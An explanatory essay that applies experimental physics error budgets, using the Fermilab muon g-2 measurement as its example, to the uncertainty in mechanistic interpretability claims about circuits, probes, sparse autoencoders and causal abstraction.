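# Error budgets from experimental physics applied to interpretability claims

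## What an error budget is, and what interpretability measures

An error budget is a table that lists each source of uncertainty in a measurement, its estimated size and how the sources combine into a total. Experimental physicists publish one with most precision results, so that readers can see which sources contribute most to the uncertainty. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of trained neural networks. An *interpretability claim* is a statement about what some part of a trained network represents or does. For example, a claim might be that a few dozen components of a language model identify which person a sentence refers to, or that a particular pattern of internal numbers encodes whether a statement is true. These claims also rest on measurements, but researchers often publish them without estimating how far off they might be, as Méloux, Portet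 and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

### Statistical and systematic uncertainty

A measurement starts from a *measured quantity*, the precisely defined thing whose value the experimenter wants. Metrologists, who study measurement, call it the measurand, and statisticians call it the estimand. Suppose it is the length of a table that is exactly 200 cm long, and each centimetre on the experimenter's ruler is one per cent too long. Repeated readings will differ slightly, such as 197.9, 198.1 and 198.0 cm. This scatter causes *statistical uncertainty*, the spread that comes from finite or random samples. It shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so the average of a hundred readings has a tenth of the statistical uncertainty of a single one.

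The average settles at 198 cm, however, and further readings with the same ruler will never move it towards 200. *Systematic uncertainty* is the possible shift in a result caused by the instrument, the method or the assumptions, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that this uncertainty persists even with infinite data unless someone corrects the faulty assumption.

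In *Systematic Errors*, the particle physicist Barlow describes a steel ruler that was calibrated at 15 °C and then used in a warmer laboratory, where it expanded. If the experimenter knows both temperatures and the expansion coefficient, a correction removes the whole effect and leaves no systematic uncertainty. If the experimenter forgets about the expansion, that is a mistake. Statistics may help to reveal it but offers no rule for what to do next. If the experimenter knows that the ruler has expanded but knows the laboratory temperature only to within a few degrees, the uncertainty in the correction is a systematic uncertainty. Physicists use "error" for both statistical and systematic uncertainties, so an error budget lists uncertainties rather than mistakes.

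According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, a typical experiment in the 1950s and 1960s collected a few hundred events at best, and its statistical uncertainty of around 10% outweighed the systematic uncertainties. As samples grew to tens of thousands of events or more, the statistical uncertainty fell to about 0.1%, and physicists could no longer just guess at the systematic ones. Interpretability researchers may reach this point sooner, because they can often generate thousands of test sentences from a template with little effort.

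### Why the parts add in quadrature

Let one source shift a result by *x* and another by *y*. The square of the total shift is *x*² + *y*² + 2*xy*. If the sources are independent, the two shifts have opposite signs as often as they have the same sign, and over many imagined repetitions the 2*xy* term averages to zero. Writing σ for the typical size of a shift, what survives is

σ² = σₓ² + σᵧ²

The total uncertainty is therefore the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties, which physicists call adding "in quadrature". *Practical statistics for particle physics* (Barlow, 2019) gives the example of a result of 12.2 with a statistical uncertainty of 0.3 and a systematic uncertainty of 0.4, which combine to 0.5. Plain addition would give 0.7 because it ignores the chance that the two errors partly cancel.

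The rule fails when the sources of error are correlated. Barlow calculates the ratio of volume to surface area for a cylinder with a radius of 123 ± 2 mm and a height of 456 ± 3 mm. Volume and area both depend on the same two measurements, so an error in the radius shifts both in the same direction and largely cancels in the ratio. Treating them as independent gives an uncertainty of 1.89 mm, three times the correct 0.62 mm. Quadrature can also understate the total, because two correlated errors that always shift a result in the same direction add in full.

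### A real budget: the muon's magnetism

The muon is a heavier, short-lived relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. A number called *g* describes the magnet's strength. The simplest quantum theory of the muon predicts that *g* is exactly 2. The small excess, written as *a* = (*g* − 2)/2, is sensitive to every kind of particle in nature, so physicists measure it to test whether their list of particles is complete.

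The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, circulated muons in a ring-shaped magnet between 2018 and 2023. It compared two frequencies: the rate at which the muons' spin turns relative to their direction of travel, and the rate at which protons in water turn in the same magnetic field. The ratio of these frequencies, combined with a few constants from other experiments, gives the value of *a*. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, give the combined result as 0.001165920705, with a total uncertainty of 127 parts per billion (ppb), equivalent to about an eighth of a millimetre in a kilometre.

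The total has three parts: 98 ppb statistical, 78 ppb systematic and 22 ppb from the external constants. In quadrature,

√(98² + 78² + 22²) = √(9,604 + 6,084 + 484) = √16,172 ≈ 127

Squaring the entries makes large ones count for much more than small ones. Perfect knowledge of the external constants would lower the total only to 125 ppb. Four times as many muons would halve the statistical entry and lower the total to about 95 ppb, but even an unlimited number could not lower it below 81 ppb unless the physicists also improved the apparatus or the analysis.

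Aguillard and colleagues itemise the uncertainties for the data from 2021 to 2023, which make up about 70% of the full dataset. The systematic uncertainty for these data is 76 ppb, close to the 78 ppb for the combined result, and the total uncertainty is 139 ppb.

| Source | Shift applied to the result (ppb) | Uncertainty (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of muons (statistical) | – | 114 |
| Spin frequency: detector gain, overlapping pulses, beam oscillation | – | 30 |
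| Electric fields acting on muons with slightly wrong momentum | +347 | 27 |
| Vertical motion of the muons | +175 | 9 |
| Muons lost from the beam | 0 | 2 |
| Muon lifetime varying with momentum | +26 | 27 |
| Detectors favouring some decay positions | −33 | 15 |
| Magnetic field: calibration, mapping, tracking | – | 48 |
| Brief fields from the magnets that steer muons into orbit | +37 | 22 |
| Brief fields from the electric focusing plates | +21 | 20 |
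| External constants | – | 22 |
| Total (from unrounded entries) | +572 | 139 |

The middle column lists corrections, like the thermal correction to the steel rule. When the physicists can estimate a known effect, they adjust the result for it and put only the remaining uncertainty in the last column. The corrections add up to four times the final uncertainty, so leaving them out would have put the result well outside its stated uncertainty.

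Each line combines smaller entries. The detectors record the positrons that muons decay into, and the detectors' gain (how strongly they respond to a given energy) drifts slightly while a batch of muons circulates. This drift changes which positrons pass the energy threshold and so biases the measured frequency. Its slow component contributes 11 to 22 ppb, depending on the period. Two low-energy positrons that arrive almost together can look like one high-energy positron, and these overlapping pulses add 5 to 6 ppb. For the magnetic field, a trolley with 17 probes maps the ring every three to seven days, which contributes about 30 ppb.

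One entry in the error budget covers a disagreement between two probes. The collaboration compared the water probe used for its field calibration with a probe from a Japanese experiment four times between 2019 and 2024. The probes differed by 63 and 58 ppb in the first two comparisons, each with an uncertainty of about 17 ppb, but agreed within the uncertainties in the last two. The physicists found no cause, so they enlarged the stated uncertainty until all four comparisons were compatible. This added 25 ppb, the largest uncertainty in the calibration. Barlow accepts such a step only as a last resort, after the experimenter has checked the test, searched for a mistake and asked colleagues, because an unexplained discrepancy may be a sign of a larger problem.

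An error budget has no entry for mistakes. While analysing its newest data, the collaboration found a sign error in a correction to its 2019 and 2020 results. Fixing it shifted those results by 32 ppb, and two other revisions brought the total shift to 98 ppb, about half the uncertainty published for those years. The physicists settled these changes before removing the secret offset that hid the new result from them.

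That offset is one of several practices that make the figures in a budget believable. *Calibration* means running a method on a case with a known answer and recording how far off the method is. A *null test* runs the method on a case known to lack what the method is meant to detect. In a *blind analysis*, the researchers fix every choice before anyone can see the result. In a *replication*, other people make a new measurement of the same quantity, rather than just rerunning the original code on the original data.

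### What interpretability methods produce

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for every token, called its *activations*. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that remains a standard test subject, each vector has 768 numbers. Researchers can read activations exactly and without disturbing them, which muon physicists cannot do with a beam, but interpreting the numbers is difficult. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. It distinguishes two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and ask what each part does; in concept-based interpretability, they start from a human concept and look for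 the part that corresponds to it.

*Attention heads* are the components that carry information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. For a given text, each head produces a table of weights (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and a vector that it adds to the activations. Sharkey and colleagues warn that heads, like neurons, often serve several functions, so the weights, though easy to plot, may not explain what a head does.

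To find out whether a head matters for a task, researchers intervene. *Activation patching* replaces an internal value of the network with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". Suppose the network scores "Mary" 3 points above "John". The researcher runs a second prompt with the names altered, copies one head's activation from that run into the first, and sees the lead fall to 1 point. The head's patching score is then 1 − 3 = −2. As Méloux and colleagues write it, for a component *e*, a clean input *x* and an altered input *x*′,

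S(*e*, *x*, *x*′) = output of the patched run − output of the clean run

Activation patching yields one number per component per pair of inputs. The patch can insert a value from an altered run into a clean run, but many studies restore a clean value in an altered run. A reader needs to know which version produced a score.

For a single pair of prompts, this number is exact, and a rerun would reproduce it. A claim about sentences of this type in general has statistical uncertainty, because the researcher must estimate the average score over all such sentences from a sample. Exact patching also takes a lot of compute, since it requires two runs of the network for every connection and every prompt. Researchers therefore often use a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect from the slope of the output, or how fast the output responds to tiny changes in the activation.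 This estimate is inaccurate where the response is curved, and adding prompts does not correct the error, so a physicist would list it as a systematic uncertainty.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. A typical search scores every connection, averages the scores over the prompts and keeps the connections that pass some threshold. The resulting list of connections is a wiring diagram. To judge it, researchers measure *faithfulness*, how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces the full network's behaviour. One version is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network. More than one circuit may score well. Méloux and colleagues stress *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well.

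A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's activations. A researcher might collect activations for a thousand true and a thousand false sentences, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. This gives an accuracy and, if the probe is linear, as is common, a direction in the space of activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, because a probe picks up correlations.

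A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites the activations at each token as a combination of a few of them, each with its own strength. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, where a neuron mixes several. Goodfire, a company that builds such tools, describes features this way in its blog post *on optimism for interpretability*.

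Unlike a ruler, a probe or SAE is trained on the network it is used to study. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) contrasts this with reading neurons directly, which requires no second trained model. The second model has its own training data and settings, which can affect the reading. Interpretability results also differ in form. Patching scores, accuracies and faithfulness are numbers, so each can be reported with a ±. A circuit is a list and an SAE's main product is a dictionary, so adding errors in quadrature has no direct meaning for either until someone chooses a number to describe how much they vary.

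### Who has asked for error reporting

Machine-learning conferences already ask for statistical error bars. NeurIPS, one of the largest, asks for them in its author checklist (reproduced in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2025) on the experiments that support a paper's main claims, with a statement of what variability they capture. The checklist's examples are mostly sources of random variation, such as how the data were split. In October 2025, Méloux and colleagues asked interpretability researchers to repeat circuit searches on resampled data and to routinely report how stable the circuits are. Two months later, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) called on researchers to state the estimand, assumptions, null tests and uncertainty of each finding, by analogy with clinical trials, where an effect size isn't trusted without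 a confidence interval.

In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, the ex-CERN physicist Andrey Seryakov wants researchers to report systematic uncertainties alongside statistical ones. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) documents six ways in which common measurements on language models fail by returning a plausible number instead of an error message. Its evidence comes from four models within a single research programme. *Calibrated concept profiles*, from November, argues that reading neurons can become a measurement with a unit, a stated resolution and a declared set of inputs to which it applies.

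How much of the physicists' practice carries over to interpretability is an open question. Some of it should be easier with a network than with a muon, because a researcher can read every activation exactly and repeat an intervention at will. Other parts require conditions that hold for the muon but may not hold for a network, such as the measured quantity having one true value.

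## Saying what is measured, and whether it has one true value

The muon physicists could draw up their error budget because everyone agreed on what *a* stood for. The claim "this head matters for this task" does not yet refer to a number, so a researcher must say which quantity would settle it before attaching an uncertainty to it.

### From a claim to a quantity

The patching score S(*e*, *x*, *x*′) describes one component and one pair of inputs. A claim about the task in general concerns an average of these scores:

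M(*e*) = average of S(*e*, *x*, *x*′) over all pairs (*x*, *x*′) in a stated set

The stated set determines which sentences count as examples of the task and which inputs supply the replacement values. The researcher must also choose a scale for the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compare three: the probability of the right answer, the difference between the network's raw scores for the right and wrong answers, and the change in its whole distribution of outputs. The direction of patching also affects what is tested. Putting an altered value into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while putting a clean value into an altered run tests whether the component is enough to restore it.

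Once these choices are written down, M(*e*) has exactly one value. The network is a fixed function, so in principle anyone could compute that value by running every pair.

The choice of replacement inputs affects what the score measures. For example, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a head might record only whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. If the replacement prompt is "When Alice and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the repeated name is second in both prompts, so the head's output is the same and its score is zero. If the replacement is "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to", the head's record flips, the network's answer moves towards "John", and the score is large and negative. A thousand more prompts of each type would make both averages more precise but leave them just as far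 apart. Both averages are correct, because the first measures whether the head carries the identity of the names and the second measures whether it carries their order.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a pair of prompts that differ in whether they name Angela Merkel or Joe Biden. Patching between them finds the components that distinguish the two people. It misses components that respond to both in the same way, such as any that detect a political leader or represent that the answer should be a country.

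The method of corrupting a prompt makes a large difference in real networks. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the subject either by swapping it for a similar one ("The Colosseum") or by adding random noise to its token vectors. They then restored the clean activations of five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects the peak was barely visible, and across their settings the noise peaks were two to five times as high. In GPT-2 small, noise changed the sign of one head's score, making the head appear harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps the network by signalling that a name has occurred before.

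Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping instead. If they are right, the noise method has a systematic error when the measured quantity concerns ordinary sentences, but its result is the right one when the quantity concerns the network's response to damaged input.

When a report leaves such a choice open, its result has what metrologists call *definitional uncertainty*, which comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measured quantity. A steel bar one metre long grows by about 12 micrometres with each degree of warming, so "the length of this bar" covers a range of values until someone states a temperature. A better ruler cannot narrow that range. For a patching score with unstated replacement inputs, the range may run from zero to the whole effect, as it does for the imaginary head. Describing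 those inputs in a sentence or two of the paper would remove most of the uncertainty.

### A concept that a probe can read and the network may not use

A well-defined number can still be irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch as a separate kind of failure from statistical error. In its example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept from a network's activations and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept.

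In one of its experiments, a linear probe on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probe already explained about 45% of the variation in location when applied to the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up before its first layer runs. Probe accuracy at a later layer therefore partly reflects information that the layers did not have to compute.

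Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Probe accuracy bears only on the first condition. Suppose a network classifies film reviews as favourable or not, and a probe predicts the length of each review from the network's activations with an accuracy of 95 ± 1%. That figure may be correct even if the network does not use length to classify the reviews.

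To test whether the network uses review length, the researcher has to intervene, for example by erasing the direction that the probe found and checking whether the verdicts change. If they don't change, the network may not use review length, or it may contain a second copy of the information that the erasure missed.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

Econometricians use the term *identification assumptions* for the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state these assumptions. For activation patching, they list three: the circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the behaviour, the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and the output score captures the behaviour. For sparse autoencoders, their list includes the assumptions that the dictionary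 matches the network's own units and that its features do not split into simpler ones.

In May 2026, Lin and Liu reported an audit of ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. A single coder answered four questions about each paper.

| Question | Answers across ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name a basis for it? | Explicit claim with a basis: 0; explicit claim without one: 2; implied claim: 8 |
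| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | In a dedicated section: 0; in part: 6; not at all: 4 |
| Does the paper test whether the claim could be false? | Yes: 0; sensitivity analysis only: 3; no: 7 |
| Does a performance score, such as faithfulness, stand in for the assumptions? | Yes: 5; partly: 3; no: 2 |

Both papers that separated scores from assumptions were written to show how such scores can mislead. In one, patching the apparently correct direction changed the behaviour as expected, but so did patching a direction at right angles to it, so the size of the effect could not show which direction the network relied on.

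The sample is too small, and too deliberately chosen, to show how common the problem is. Even if Lin and Liu had drawn the ten papers at random, finding no dedicated section in any of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of all papers having one. They present the audit as support for an argument and decline to estimate prevalence.

A follow-up on 30 papers adds less evidence than its size suggests. Two coders found no paper with a dedicated section in the main text, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one. They agreed in 57% of cases on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Either 19 or 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

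The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want each paper to number its assumptions, give the evidence for each, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. The last requirement is the closest to an error budget. They expect the objection that these disclosures would become boilerplate, and suggest telling reviewers to look for real tests.

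### Many circuits for one behaviour

An error bar makes sense only if the quantity being measured has a true value. A fully defined patching score does, but researchers usually want to know which circuit performs a task or which algorithm the network runs, and those questions may have many equally good answers.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network's behaviour was completely known, so the only question was how the network produced it.

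They first searched every possible subset of the network for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

They then worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, for example as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". To check whether some neurons carry an intermediate step of an algorithm, a researcher replaces their values with those from a second input, makes the same substitution in the algorithm, and compares the two outputs. The share of cases in which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms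 on the XOR network and found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' steps to neurons with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped the densest circuits and any interpretation that spread one gate over several neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

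The totals depend on what counts as a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons, so a small change in location counts as much as a change of algorithm. A person describing the XOR network would not need 45,543 separate accounts. Two different algorithms both fit perfectly, however, and that is a greater difficulty because it does not depend on the count.

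Language models seem to have the same problem, although nobody can list all the circuits in one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and inputs with common, rarer or mixed tokens. The circuits differed in their connections, but those found on one type of token also worked on the others. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of a set of interchangeable circuits. The same procedure could detect real differences, since in small networks trained to follow two different rules it found both the different connections and the different functions.

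### Too little evidence or too many pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of non-identifiability. *Underspecification* means the evidence is too weak to distinguish between explanations, as when many probes fit the same activations equally well. *Overdetermination* means the network contains several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict something from activations, while overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene.

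The paper works through a minimal case of overdetermination. An input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals *X*. A circuit that keeps only A, with B fixed at 0, reproduces this behaviour perfectly. So do a circuit that keeps only B and one that keeps both. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both nodes but gives no reason to pick A over B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

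Patching scores are also misleading here. Patching A's value for *X* = 0 into a run with *X* = 1 doesn't change the output, because B keeps it at 1. A therefore scores zero, and B scores zero for the same reason, although the output depends entirely on the two nodes together. Patching a value of 1 into either node in a run with *X* = 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, so each node scores 1. Both results are exact. The first shows that neither node is necessary on its own, and the second shows that either is sufficient.

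Interventions on single nodes show which circuit is right. Each test sets *X* to 0, forces one node to 1, and compares the network's output with each circuit's prediction. If a circuit leaves out a node, it predicts that intervening on that node will not change the output.

| | Ordinary inputs | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | equals *X* | 1 | 1 |
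| Circuit with A only | equals *X* | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | equals *X* | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | equals *X* | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches every column. Here, the apparent lack of a true answer came from asking too few questions.

### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough map

More interventions do not help if the explanation is flexible enough to fit all their results. Causal abstraction is among the strictest standards for saying that a network implements an algorithm. It requires a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, so that intervening on a variable has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. Concepts seldom correspond to single neurons, so researchers usually rotate a layer's activations into new coordinates before looking for the variables.

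The definition allows functions other than rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible function is allowed, every algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto every network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must preserve enough information to distinguish any two inputs, and for each possible output it must have some state that produces it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for most networks in use, though they don't always hold.

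Roughly speaking, each layer still contains the whole input, so a complex enough function can compute the algorithm's variable from it and store the result wherever the researcher looks. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the function performed.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the order of the names, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a flexible map reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy throughout training, even before the model could do the task. It did so for untrained networks too. With a linear map, this accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

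Geiger and colleagues connect this theorem to an older philosophical dispute. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under loose definitions almost any physical system implements any computation, and later philosophers hoped that causal conditions would exclude such trivial cases. The theorem shows that causal conditions are not enough to exclude them without limits on the map.

### What researchers can do about it

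To restrict the explanations that count, most researchers accept only linear maps, on the grounds that networks seem to store many concepts as directions and that later layers can easily read information in this form. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction plausible for their own data but cannot justify it formally, and they cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even some linear maps link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable sought. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The restriction to linear maps is therefore an identification assumption, and a paper that relies on it should say so. A preference for simplicity has limits too, and did not single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues.

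Richer interventions are the natural remedy for overdetermination. Where at least one candidate fits perfectly, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. A researcher can set any activation to any value, so the difficulty is knowing which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody has a list of those contexts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions need not show where in the network each variable is represented.

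If several explanations remain, the researcher can report all of them. Before anyone has forced a node to a value in the network with two copies, the result to report is that either pathway is sufficient. Physicists do something similar when they write 12.2 ± 0.5, which stands for a range of values that the data allow. A family of circuits needs a different kind of summary, such as what its members have in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the connections shared across most token types recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. What the circuits share is much less informative when they implement different algorithms, as in the XOR network.

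The remaining option is to judge explanations by what people can do with them. Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no limits on the map, a network implements a great many algorithms, but they think a good explanation also predicts what the network will do on untried inputs. The contorted maps can fail this test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new variants of a task.

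*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction, as usually defined, either holds or does not, which leaves no way to describe an explanation that is partly right. Judging an explanation by the share of new inputs on which it predicts correctly allows for degrees of success. Once the new inputs are specified, that share has one true value and can carry an ordinary error bar. The resulting claim is narrower, because an explanation that predicts well on one range of inputs may fail outside it, and two incompatible explanations may predict equally well.

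Stating the steel bar's temperature removes most of the doubt about its length, and the rest is a range in micrometres that fits into an error budget. The comparison with physics breaks down for circuits, because stating the inputs, the replacements, the output scale and even a preference for small circuits can still leave several of them, and the differences between them have no natural unit. Their predictions do have a unit, so they can be compared. In the network with two copies, all three circuits that fit the ordinary behaviour give the same output on ordinary inputs, so the choice between them adds no uncertainty to predictions for those inputs. When A is disabled and *X* is 1, however, the circuit with only A predicts 0 and the other two predict 1. A researcher who had not yet run that intervention could enter this disagreement in an error budget as a systematic uncertainty on the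 prediction.

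## Calibrating methods on networks whose workings are known

The muon physicists checked their magnetic-field probes against a standard probe, so they knew how far off each reading was. Interpretability researchers can similarly check a circuit search or a sparse autoencoder against a network whose workings they already know. Nobody can certify how a normally trained language model works, so researchers have to build these reference networks themselves.

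### Calibration and closure tests in physics

Suppose a physicist wants to know how many gamma rays a rock emits each second. The detector catches only a fraction of them, so the physicist first puts a reference source in the rock's place. The source's certificate gives an output of 10,000 gamma rays per second, with an uncertainty of 3%. The detector counts 800 per second, so its efficiency is 8%. With the rock in place, the detector counts 200 per second, and dividing by 0.08 to correct for the missed gamma rays gives an emission rate of 2,500 per second. The certificate's 3% uncertainty carries over to this result as a systematic uncertainty of 75 per second.

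That figure is enough only if the rock resembles the source. A detector's efficiency depends on the energy of the gamma rays, and the rock may emit at an energy that no reference source provides. In that case, the physicist measures the efficiency with several sources at energies above and below the rock's, draws a smooth curve through the results, and adds an uncertainty for the curve's shape.

A *closure test* checks a whole analysis instead of one instrument. Physicists choose a value for the measured quantity, simulate the data the detector would record if that value were true, and run the data through every step of the analysis, including corrections. The analysis "closes" if it returns the chosen value within the statistical uncertainty. If the result is always 2% too high, they have found a bias. The test cannot expose an error that the simulation and the analysis share, so physicists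 often simulate the test data with different software from that used to derive the corrections.

### Programs compiled into weights

The most certain known case in interpretability is a network compiled from a program instead of trained. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The programming language has two main kinds of operation. One acts on each token separately, as a layer of neurons does, and the other moves information between tokens, as an attention head does. The compiler draws a graph of the program's steps, works out which values each step can produce, translates each step into neurons or an attention head, and arranges these in layers. It gives each variable separate dimensions.

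One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far were the letter x. The compiled network stores 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input and some constants, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the running fraction. One layer of neurons and one attention head perform the whole computation, and the other two layers do nothing. If a circuit search includes an idle layer or misses the attention head, a researcher can count the error.

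Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. Compiled networks also lack *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Lindner and colleagues created some overlap by compressing a compiled network into fewer dimensions, but the components that had done nothing before still did nothing.

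### Networks trained to follow a given circuit

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers to implement known circuits. Their benchmark has 86 small networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task. They assigned each step of the program to a component of the network and then trained the network with three penalties. The first penalizes wrong answers. The second applies when matching interventions on the network and the program give different outputs. The third applies when replacing a component outside the circuit changes the output.

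An earlier version of this training lacked the third penalty, and components outside the intended circuit performed part of the computation. The 16 networks in the main evaluation, which were trained with the penalty, passed both intervention tests on every validation example.

The reference circuits for these networks still carry some uncertainty. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, some components outside it did too. They think this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers also distrust using zeros. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten of the reference circuits on their own, filling in the rest of each network with values from other inputs. The circuits reproduced between 97.33% and 100% of the networks'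 answers.

Gupta and colleagues then compared five search methods on the 16 networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the components. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two methods. Attribution patching, the slope-based shortcut, did poorly. A refined version that averages the slope over several points between the two inputs (*integrated gradients*) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

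Some of the shortcut's poor score may be due to the test networks. Gupta and colleagues found that slopes in these networks were unusually small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every test was passed. A method that relies on slopes might do better on a network with ordinary training.

### Turning a score into a correction

Suppose a search on a network built with 100 true connections finds 80 of them and adds 20 false ones. Its *recall*, the share of true connections it finds, is 80%. Its *precision*, the share of reported connections that are true, is also 80%. On a new network, the same search reports 260 connections. If both rates still hold, 208 of these are real and make up 80% of the circuit, so the full circuit has 208 / 0.8 = 260 connections. The reported size needs no correction because the misses and false additions cancel, but the list still contains 52 false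 connections and omits 52 true ones.

Precision often changes from one network to another, because it depends on how many wrong connections the search could have picked. Say the built network had 1,100 possible connections, of which 1,000 were not in the circuit. The search wrongly accepted 20 of those, or 2%. If the new network has 10,000 possible connections and the 2% rate holds there, the number of true connections *T* follows from

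260 = 0.80 *T* + 0.02 (10,000 − *T*)

which gives *T* ≈ 77. The search found about 62 of these, and the other 198 or so connections on its list are false. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The corrected size is also very uncertain. A count of 20 false connections has a statistical uncertainty of about √20 ≈ 4.5, so the false acceptance rate is 2.0 ± 0.45%. That uncertainty alone could move the estimate of 77 by more than 50 in either direction. A larger set of built networks would reduce it, but would not settle whether precision or the false acceptance rate carries over.

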